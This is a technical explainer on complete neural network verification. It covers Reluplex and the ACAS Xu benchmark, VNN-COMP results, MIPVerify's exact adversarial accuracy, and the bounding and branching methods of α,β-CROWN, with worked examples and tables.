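Reluplex also narrows the variables' ranges as it runs, which can settle a ReLU's state without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the solver rules out that case. It can also trace which split caused the contradiction, so if the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it can undo the last three at once.

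The Reluplex implementation uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 pivots (the exchanges of variables that simplex performs) and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

The paper compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on eight simple questions with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat two each, and CVC4 and Z3 none. The answer to all eight questions was sat, so the comparison shows that Reluplex was much better at finding solutions but does not show how the tools compared at proving that none exists.

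### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

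Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) determine which network to use. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and five outputs, which score the possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, the reverse of the convention for the classifiers above.

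Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests can't rule out a bad advisory between the tested points, which is why Katz and colleagues chose these networks for Reluplex.

### Ten safety rules

Most of the queries in the Reluplex paper tested ten rules about what the networks should advise in whole regions of the input space, rather than local robustness. Rule 7, for instance, covers intruders at any distance up to 60,760 feet, in any direction and with any heading.

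Like a robustness query, each query here consists of a range for each input and linear conditions on the outputs. Rule 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A counterexample is an input in that region where "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four advisories, so the query joins four inequalities with "and". Rule 5 requires "strong right" in its region. A counterexample is an input there where at least one other advisory scores as low or lower, so the query joins the inequalities with "or", as a robustness query does.

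The results below give total running times, without the queries that timed out.

| Rule | Unsat | Sat | Timeout | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
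| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
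| 9. Intruder near after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 130 | 36 | 5 | 243.7 |

The solved queries took about ten days of running time and three million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. The longest chain of nested splits averaged between 21 and 69, depending on the rule, so most of the 300 ReLUs never needed a split.

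Some sat instances were hard for Reluplex and took longer than unsat ones. Reluplex used the same procedure to look for counterexamples and proofs, without a separate attack. The 35 counterexamples to rule 2 took an average of 39 minutes each, while the only proof for that rule took less than 8 minutes. Proofs for rule 4 averaged 5 minutes, and the counterexample to rule 8 took 11 hours. The rules cover different regions, so these times don't isolate the effect of a sat or unsat answer on running time.

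A sat answer didn't always mean the network was at fault. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of rule 2 later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to rule 8, by contrast, was a real discrepancy between a network and the original lookup table. Simulations had shown the same problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

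### Robustness at five points

In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the 45 networks. They picked five arbitrary inputs and, for each, asked whether the advisory could change within five different ℓ∞ radii. The table gives each answer with its time in seconds.

| Point | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 609 | sat, 24 | sat, 239 | sat, 135 |
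| 2 | unsat, 5 | unsat, 57 | unsat, 285 | unsat, 1,167 | unsat, 5,880 |
| 3 | unsat, 1 | unsat, 53 | unsat, 99 | unsat, 436 | unsat, 863 |
| 4 | unsat, 7 | unsat, 656 | sat, 1,168 | sat, 977 | sat, 2 |
| 5 | unsat, 6 | unsat, 221 | unsat, 1,331 | unsat, 4,344 | unsat, 14,560 |

Nineteen answers are unsat and six are sat. Points 1 and 4 change from unsat to sat between radii 0.025 and 0.05, and the other three are robust at every radius tested. No point goes from sat back to unsat as the radius grows, a reversal that would have revealed an error in the solver.

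The time for an unsat answer rises with the radius at every point. At point 5 it rises from 6 seconds to four hours, because a larger box leaves more ReLUs undecided. Being close to the threshold also seems to affect the time. At ε = 0.025, the proofs for points 1 and 4 took more than 600 seconds each, while the proofs for the other points took 53 to 221 seconds.

The times for sat answers follow no such pattern. At point 4 they fall from 1,168 seconds just above the threshold to 2 seconds at the largest radius, perhaps because larger regions make counterexamples easier to find. At point 1, however, the query with the smallest sat radius took the least time. With only six sat answers, luck in the search could explain either result.

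The paper also describes global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs get similar scores. The query for it covers the whole input space and contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

### The same questions with a limit of 116 seconds

Katz and a larger group presented Reluplex's successor, Marabou, in 2019. It supports piecewise linear functions besides the ReLU and can produce proofs of its unsat answers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the original Reluplex algorithm to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

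The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark and are still part of VNN-COMP. The 2026 competition applies rules 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six rules to one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The 2017 experiments left out 15 of these instances. Ladner and colleagues explain that the limit of 116 seconds per instance keeps the whole set within six hours.

Marabou was not entered in 2026 or in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Three tools solved all 186 instances in 2026, 139 of them unsat and 47 sat: α,β-CROWN; PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List; and Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The table compares them with four other entrants.

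| Tool | Unsat, of 139 | Sat, of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 139 | 47 |
| CORA (Technical University of Munich) | 137 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT (George Mason University) | 139 | 44 |
| NNV (Vanderbilt University) | 130 | 47 |
| SuperSimple (RWTH Aachen University) | 54 | 38 |

CORA and NNV missed only unsat instances, and NeuralSAT missed only sat ones. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack, then tries to prove robustness with an incomplete method, and never splits. Its attack alone solved 81% of the sat instances, but its incomplete method proved only 39% of the unsat ones, so most of the proofs on this benchmark need more than basic bounds.

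Solving times have also fallen sharply. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours for each network it solved on Rule 1, while PyRAT took at most 6 seconds on any of the first 55 instances in the 2026 results. Better algorithms account for only part of the gain, because the hardware also differs and most of the 2026 entrants used graphics processors. Tools still differ in which answer they reach faster. Among those 55 instances, α,β-CROWN took less than half a second on each of the six sat ones and typically about two seconds on the unsat ones, whereas PyRAT took up to 5.8 seconds on the sat ones and at most 2.8 seconds on the unsat ones.

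Since three tools now solve every instance in the original set, it no longer separates the best verifiers. The 2026 competition also included two other ACAS Xu sets of 50 instances each, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu. Every instance in monotonic_acasxu is sat, and four of the five tools with results solved all 50. In isomorphic_acasxu, 46 instances are unsat and 4 are sat. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 of these, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38. PyRAT finished ahead of Vibecheck because it proved 40 instances unsat to Vibecheck's 34, even though Vibecheck found all four counterexamples and PyRAT found none.

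## MIPVerify and the exact adversarial accuracy of image classifiers

The robustness experiment in the Reluplex paper covered five inputs to one network. To measure the robustness of a whole image classifier, researchers run the same check on every test image at one fixed radius. The network's adversarial accuracy is the share of images for which it gives the correct label everywhere in the box around the image. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, were the first to compute this number exactly for classifiers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their verifier, MIPVerify, settled all 10,000 test images for five networks.

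### A 0-1 variable for each undecided ReLU

MIPVerify turns each query into a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. Solvers such as Gurobi accept these programs.

Take a ReLU with input z and output h, where z lies between the bounds l and u. If z stays on one side of zero, the ReLU is stable and needs no extra variable. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and MIPVerify adds a variable a that must equal 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

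h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

For h₁ in the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.5, l = −1 and u = 1, which gives:

| General form | For h₁ | If a₁ = 0 | If a₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 | h₁ ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | h₁ ≥ z₁ | h₁ ≥ z₁ | h₁ ≥ z₁ |
| h ≤ u·a | h₁ ≤ a₁ | h₁ ≤ 0 | h₁ ≤ 1 |
| h ≤ z − l(1 − a) | h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 − a₁ | h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 | h₁ ≤ z₁ |
| Together | h₁ = max(0, z₁) | h₁ = 0 and z₁ ≤ 0 | h₁ = z₁ and z₁ ≥ 0 |

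In each column, two of the inequalities fix h₁, and the bounds on z₁ make one of the others redundant. When a₁ = 0, for example, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1 excludes nothing because z₁ is at least −1.

The solver starts by letting a₁ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2h₁ ≤ z₁ + 1, or h₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2, which is the sloping side of Ehlers's triangle. If that relaxation doesn't settle the query, the solver sets a₁ to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other. These are the inactive and active cases from the hand calculation.

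### Why loose bounds cost time

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but loose bounds make the triangle larger and the search longer. If the solver had only l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons of the example, perhaps computed for a box twice as wide, the relaxed margin at ε = 0.5 would drop from −0.1 to −1.1. In the case where h₁ is inactive, the relaxed margin would drop from 0.4, which was enough to close the case, to −0.1. That case would then need another split, and the proof would take all seven cases instead of five.

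Tight bounds also take time to compute, so MIPVerify begins with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs only for ReLUs whose state is still undecided. Tightening the bounds on a ReLU already shown to be stable would gain nothing. The same bounds can rule out wrong classes, since a class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score can never be the predicted class.

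Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of these choices by removing them one at a time and verifying the same MNIST network at ε = 0.1:

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Complete version | 3.5 s | none |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.8 s | none |
| Bounds valid for every possible image, not just the box | 58 s | 0.47% |
| Bounds −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s | 3.0% |

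The 58 seconds exclude about an hour of initial work on bounds that the verifier could reuse for every image. With the complete version, the solver explored no branches for at least half of the images, so most of the 3.5 seconds went into computing bounds.

The number of unstable ReLUs predicts the running time better than network size does. Two of the networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs. One had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many ReLUs (48,064), but only 312 of them were unstable on average, and it took 46 seconds.

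### Every test image settled

The 3.5-second network is a small convolutional network trained to keep a certified upper bound on its worst-case loss low. It misclassifies 1.89% of the unmodified test images. At ε = 0.1, MIPVerify found a counterexample for 4.38% of the images, including those already misclassified, and proved the other 95.62% robust. This took about ten hours on eight processors.

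Before this result, the adversarial accuracy was known to be at most 95.89%, because PGD had broken 4.11% of the images, and at least 94.18%, because the best earlier certificates left 5.82% without a proof. MIPVerify settled the 171 undecided images, showing that 27 had counterexamples and 144 did not.

Tjeng and colleagues repeated the test on networks with the same architecture that were trained for larger radii. The table gives their percentages as numbers of images out of 10,000.

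| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 189 | 423 | 1,140 | 2,613 |
| Broken by PGD | 222 | 531 | 1,130 | 1,309 |
| Broken only by MIPVerify | 27 | 114 | 309 | 976 |
| Proved robust only by MIPVerify | 144 | 682 | 924 | 1,351 |
| Proved robust by earlier certificates | 9,418 | 8,250 | 6,497 | 3,751 |

PGD missed 11% of the images that had an adversarial example at ε = 0.1 (27 of 249, excluding images misclassified without any perturbation) and 43% at ε = 0.4. It failed most often on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the perturbation box. The last network's adversarial accuracy was 51.0%, but an estimate based on PGD alone would have been 60.8%.

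"Exact" here means exact for these 10,000 images, provided the solver's rounding errors did not change any answer. As an estimate for new digits from the same source, 95.62% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. This is larger than the 0.27-point gap between the PGD and exact results at ε = 0.1, but much smaller than the 9.76-point gap at ε = 0.4.

### The interval that timeouts leave

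On other networks MIPVerify reached its limit of 1,200 seconds for some images. Every test image then falls into one of four groups:

clean errors + sat + unsat + timeouts = all test images

Here "sat" counts only images that the network classifies correctly before any change. The unsat images are robust, and each timeout may or may not be, so:

unsat / total ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ (unsat + timeouts) / total

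The left-hand side is the certified accuracy, which equals the adversarial accuracy if no instance times out and is otherwise a lower bound on it. An attack alone gives only an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy, and an incomplete verifier alone gives only a lower bound.

For one of the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, MIPVerify timed out on 1,645 images, which left an especially wide interval for the network's adversarial accuracy, from 69.19% to 85.64%. An earlier incomplete verifier, matched to the way this network was trained, had certified 372 of those images. Any sound verifier's proof is valid, so combining the two sets of results raises the lower bound to 72.91%.

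The gain from complete verification varies widely between networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, collect results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For one published network at ε = 2/255, which lets each colour value change by two of its 255 steps, certified accuracy was 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one. For a network by the same researchers at ε = 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

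Both networks were trained with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training, which optimizes a network to be easy to verify. MTL-IBP combines two estimates of the worst loss in the box, one from interval arithmetic that is too high and one from a PGD attack that is usually too low.

### 60,000 queries in 2026

MTL-IBP was also used to train the six networks in Challenging Certified Training, a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark. Three of the networks are wide versions with more filters per layer. Two of the six use images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out.

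Turning the published figures into intervals requires knowing how timeouts were counted. The benchmark's table lists 1,433 timeouts for one network as 14.33%, so the percentages are shares of all 10,000 images. Kaulen and colleagues, whose work the benchmark builds on, define certified accuracy as the share of inputs for which complete verification proves robustness, so timeouts don't count as certified. The sat counts in the table below are the images left after subtracting the other three groups.

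| Network | Clean errors | Sat | Unsat (certified) | Timeouts | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 14.63% | 10.76% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 42.26% | 21.82% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
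| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 58.79% | 11.04% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 58.11% | 9.53% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255 the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy almost six points higher than the wide one. This doesn't show that it is more robust, because the interval containing its exact adversarial accuracy lies entirely inside the wide network's interval. If the same share of timeouts is actually unsat for both networks, the wide one has the higher adversarial accuracy once that share exceeds about 74%.

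The MIPVerify results suggest how uncertain that share is. Of the images that PGD and the earlier certificates had left undecided, between 58% and 86% were robust, depending on the network. The images that α,β-CROWN leaves undecided may well be different, since it is a much stronger tool. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that the images that time out are robust, and the data don't show which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust.

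Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier and the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues tested the effect of lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds. For one group of MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208. Certified accuracies were somewhat lower, but the same networks still offered the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. They conclude that a short limit is enough for choosing between training settings, and that only final published figures need a long one. They would also like certified training to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust.

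The competition used only 60 of the 60,000 queries. For each network, the designer picked two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the full set. Under the competition's six-hour cap, which allows an average of at most six minutes per instance, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with 27 unsat and 11 sat answers. These counts are useful for comparing tools, but they don't measure the networks' adversarial accuracy, because the designer deliberately oversampled slow queries.

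### The critical radius of an image

Adversarial accuracy describes a network at a single radius. If two networks each stay correct on 95 of 100 images at ε = 0.1, one might fail on all 95 at 0.11, while the other stays correct on them until 0.3. Seeing this difference requires each image's critical radius, the threshold where the verifier's answer changes from unsat to sat.

A verifier can narrow down the critical radius by binary search, since each sat or unsat answer halves the remaining range. For the two-neuron classifier, whose critical radius is 0.7, a search between 0 and 1 would return unsat at 0.5, sat at 0.75, unsat at 0.625 and unsat at 0.6875, which places the radius between 0.6875 and 0.75.

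MIPVerify can also search for the nearest counterexample directly by minimising its distance from the original image. Tjeng and colleagues found it 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at this task. They also compared the exact distances with the lower bounds that incomplete verifiers gave for the same MNIST networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, even the best of those bounds was less than half the true distance, so the incomplete verifiers would have certified a network robust up to 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

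Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, applied the query method to 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. They searched over 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If a query is unsat at 0.003 and sat at 0.005, they record 0.003, although the exact value may be 0.0035.

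A timeout disrupts such a search because it doesn't show which half of the range to discard. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several queries for the same image at once. Because robustness is monotone in the radius, one answer can make the other queries unnecessary. With two queries at a time, the average search on training images took 1.9 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for one at a time, but used about 25% more processor time. With eight at a time, it took 1.2 hours but used 2.7 times as much processor time as with one.

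If queries time out between the largest unsat radius and the smallest sat one, the critical radius lies in a wider gap. Timeouts or memory errors widened the gap in 61 of 2,301 searches. In those cases, Bosman and colleagues recorded the lower end, so their figures never overstate an image's robustness.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. In these networks, most images have fairly small critical radii and a few have much larger ones. An earlier study that used approximate radii from an incomplete verifier had reported normal distributions for some networks. With about 100 images per sample, the statistical test can reject a poor fit but can't rule out other distributions of a similar shape.

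The test found no significant difference in robustness between training and test images. Images that were robust on one network also tended to be robust on the others, although this correlation was weaker for test images. For some images, a tiny change fooled one network, but fooling another took a much larger change. The critical radius therefore depends on both the image and the network.

Bosman and colleagues then examined networks trained on adversarial examples, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic sign images. This training increased the critical radii in most cases, and most of the resulting distributions were no longer log-normal. Verification also generally required more computation. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, so many queries were left unresolved that the distributions were unreliable.

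## α,β-CROWN: how one tool searches for counterexamples and for proofs

MIPVerify leaves the search to a general-purpose integer-programming solver. α,β-CROWN, the verifier used for the 60,000 certified-training queries, does its own search and runs most of it on a graphics processor (GPU), which can bound thousands of cases at once. Ladner and colleagues note that it can also use MIPVerify's encoding on smaller networks. α,β-CROWN's developers built it from a series of methods that began with CROWN in 2018, and it won VNN-COMP in 2021, 2025 and 2026.

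### What each stage can return

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which each stage runs only if the previous one gave no answer.

| Stage | Can return sat | Can return unsat |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attack on the whole box | yes | no |
| Lower bound on the margin, without splitting | no | yes |
| Branch and bound: bounds on each part | no | yes, once every part is closed |
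| Branch and bound: attacks on the open parts | yes | no |

How far the two-neuron classifier from the hand calculation goes through this sequence depends on the radius. At ε = 0.8, PGD finds a counterexample unless all ten random starts land in the quarter of the box where both ReLUs are inactive, which has a chance of about one in a million. At ε = 0.5, every start ends at a margin of 0.4 or more, so the attack finds no counterexample. The first bound is −0.1, which is also inconclusive, so the instance goes on to branch and bound.

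Running PGD before computing bounds saves time on sat instances where it quickly finds a counterexample, but wastes time on unsat instances, which have none. Users can therefore change the order of the two steps. MathWorks, which offers its own implementation of the algorithm, lists settings for ACAS Xu that run PGD after the first bounds are computed, with 10,000 restarts.

Attacks also continue during branch and bound, because a counterexample can be easier to find in a smaller region. OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, works similarly. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a version that runs 40 steps of PGD before branching. It then tries the input at which each relaxed margin is lowest, the same check that showed the classifier was not robust at ε = 0.8. It also repeatedly runs another attack with randomly chosen step sizes and momentum.

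### Passing lines back to the input

The bounds come from CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation. For each unstable ReLU, CROWN keeps the upper side of Ehlers's triangle and replaces the two lower sides with a single line through the origin:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant:

margin = w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b

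A lower bound has to make every term as small as the lines allow. If a weight is positive, CROWN replaces h with the lower line, and if it is negative, with the upper line. A stable ReLU needs no line, since its output is exactly z or 0. The result is a linear expression in the neurons' inputs z. Each z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats the replacement, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain:

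margin ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c

The worst input in the box moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers this expression. Around a centre x₀, the bound is therefore:

a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_d|)

For the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.5, the margin is 1.4 − h₁ − h₂. Both weights are negative, so both neurons get the upper line, (z + 1)/2:

margin ≥ 1.4 − (z₁ + 1)/2 − (z₂ + 1)/2 = 0.4 − x₁

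The coefficients are a = (−1, 0), and the bound is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. This equals the bound from the full triangle relaxation, but computing it doesn't require a linear programming solver.

CROWN needs the range l to u of every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. It can get these ranges by treating each neuron as the output and running the same procedure on it. Li and colleagues compare one run to the backward pass that computes gradients in training, which takes about as long. *Fast and Complete*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, reports that bound propagation is about 100 times as fast as a linear programming verifier.

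### The slopes α

The lower line never came into play in that example, so α made no difference. It matters when a ReLU has a positive weight. Take one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin:

margin = max(0, x) − 0.5x + 0.3

(An ordinary ReLU network can produce the term −0.5x with a neuron that is always active.) The true minimum is 0.3, at x = 0. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives:

margin ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.3 ≥ 0.3 − |α − 0.5|

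When α is 0 or 1 (the two lower sides of the triangle), the bound is −0.2, which is too low to prove anything. When α is 0.5, the bound is 0.3, which is exact.

α-CROWN looks for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound itself. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time, and a poor result costs precision without affecting soundness. The slopes that are best for the margin need not be best for a neuron's range, so α-CROWN can optimise separate slopes for those ranges too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, let neurons in the same layer share these extra slopes, because a separate set for every neuron would be too large to optimise.

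### The multipliers β

Splitting a ReLU makes its output exactly linear in each branch. But CROWN then minimises over the whole box, including inputs that belong to the other branch. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the verifier has made a neuron with input z = x₁ + x₂ active, and passing the lines back gives:

margin ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ + 1.5

Over the whole box, the minimum is −1.5, at (−1, −1), but that input has z = −2, so it isn't in this branch. Within the branch, where z ≥ 0, the minimum is 0.5, at (−1, 1), so the branch contains no counterexample.

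β-CROWN enforces the split by subtracting β·z from the expression, for some β ≥ 0. Everywhere in the branch z is at least 0, so the subtraction can only lower the value, and the bound stays valid:

margin ≥ (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ + 1.5 ≥ 1.5 − |2 − β| − |1 − β|

The bound is −1.5 at β = 0, as before. It rises to −0.5 at β = 0.5 and to 0.5 for any β from 1 to 2, which closes the branch. Raising β above 2 loosens the bound. For a neuron that the verifier has made inactive, β-CROWN adds β·z instead. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes. In the two-neuron classifier, the multipliers would change nothing, because the worst point in each branch already satisfies the splits.

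The multipliers also expose branches that contain no inputs. Suppose one split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and another requires x₁ ≤ 0. Each can hold in the box, but together they require x₂ ≥ 1.5, which is outside it. Giving both splits the same multiplier β adds −β(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + βx₁ = β(1.5 − x₂) to the margin's bound, which is at least 0.5β. The bound therefore grows without limit as β rises, and the verifier can close the branch. Plain CROWN can't detect such a contradiction, so Xu and colleagues still needed a linear programming solver for completeness. Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without one. For fixed neuron ranges, its best bound equals the optimum of the linear program that includes the splits.

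They compared average results on 100 instances for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each:

| Bounding method and branching rule | Time | Branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The first two rows use figures reported by those methods' developers, so differences in hardware explain part of the gap. Even so, β-CROWN bounded over 2,000 branches a second, while linear programming bounded fewer than one every two seconds.

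BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the lower bound. FSB takes BaBSR's best candidates, computes the bounds they would give, and picks the split with the best result. When α,β-CROWN splits the input box instead, it usually picks the coordinate with the largest product of |aᵢ| and width. For the two-neuron classifier, a = (−1, 0), so it picks x₁, the same split that needed only two cases by hand. All three rules are designed to raise the lower bound, not to locate a counterexample.

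### Cutting planes

A triangle describes one neuron at a time, so even the best α and β can leave a gap. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation violate. For the two-neuron classifier at ε = 0.5, one such inequality is:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5

The cut h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5 holds because h₁ + h₂ is always 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, and none of these exceeds x₁ + 0.5 in the box. At (0.5, 0), the cut lowers the upper bound on h₁ + h₂ from the 1.5 given by the triangles to 1. Since x₁ is at most 0.5, h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 throughout the box. The margin is therefore at least 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, so the cut proves robustness without a split.

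Finding useful cuts in a large network is harder, and α,β-CROWN has two methods for it. GCP-CROWN adds general cutting planes, such as those an integer-programming solver generates, to bound propagation. BICCOS derives cuts from branches that the verifier has already closed. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that on oval22, a competition benchmark of CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN alone proved 20 instances unsat, and adding either kind of cut raised the number to 25. At most 29 of the instances could have been unsat.

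### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that is inconclusive for the whole input box often rules out counterexamples in part of it. For the classifier at ε = 0.5, the inequality margin ≥ 0.4 − x₁ rules them out wherever x₁ < 0.4. Clip-and-Verify, added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, discards that part and continues with the strip where x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Ehlers's tightening reached the same strip by solving extra linear programs. In the strip, the new lower bound on the margin is about 0.31, which completes the proof because it is positive.

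Zhou and colleagues give two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box with a formula. A counterexample must satisfy a constraint of the form a·x + c ≤ 0. If aᵢ is positive, xᵢ can be at most the value that makes the left side zero when every other term is as small as the box allows. If aᵢ is negative, the same calculation gives a lower limit. The verifier then recomputes the neurons' ranges from stored lines. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating the bounds again.

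The smallest box around the remaining region can still include inputs that the inequality excludes. Complete clipping uses the inequality directly to tighten individual neurons' ranges, with one multiplier per inequality that works much like β. A round took 0.0028 seconds on the GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy.

The table gives the number of subproblems on three benchmarks and the total time for the clipped versions. The first benchmark concerns the stability of neural-network controllers, and nn4sys concerns networks used inside computer systems. In the relaxed version here, the verifier splits first and then clips each half.

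| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping | Reduction with complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s | 96% |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 79% |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s | 52% |

Reducing the number of subproblems did not always save time. On nn4sys, complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping because it did much more work on each subproblem and avoided few of them. On harder tasks, the extra work saved time. For a controller that stabilises a small drone, the verifier had no answer after three days without clipping. It finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping.

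Clipping and cuts also work together. On four image benchmarks, the numbers of instances proved unsat were:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With clipping | With both | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
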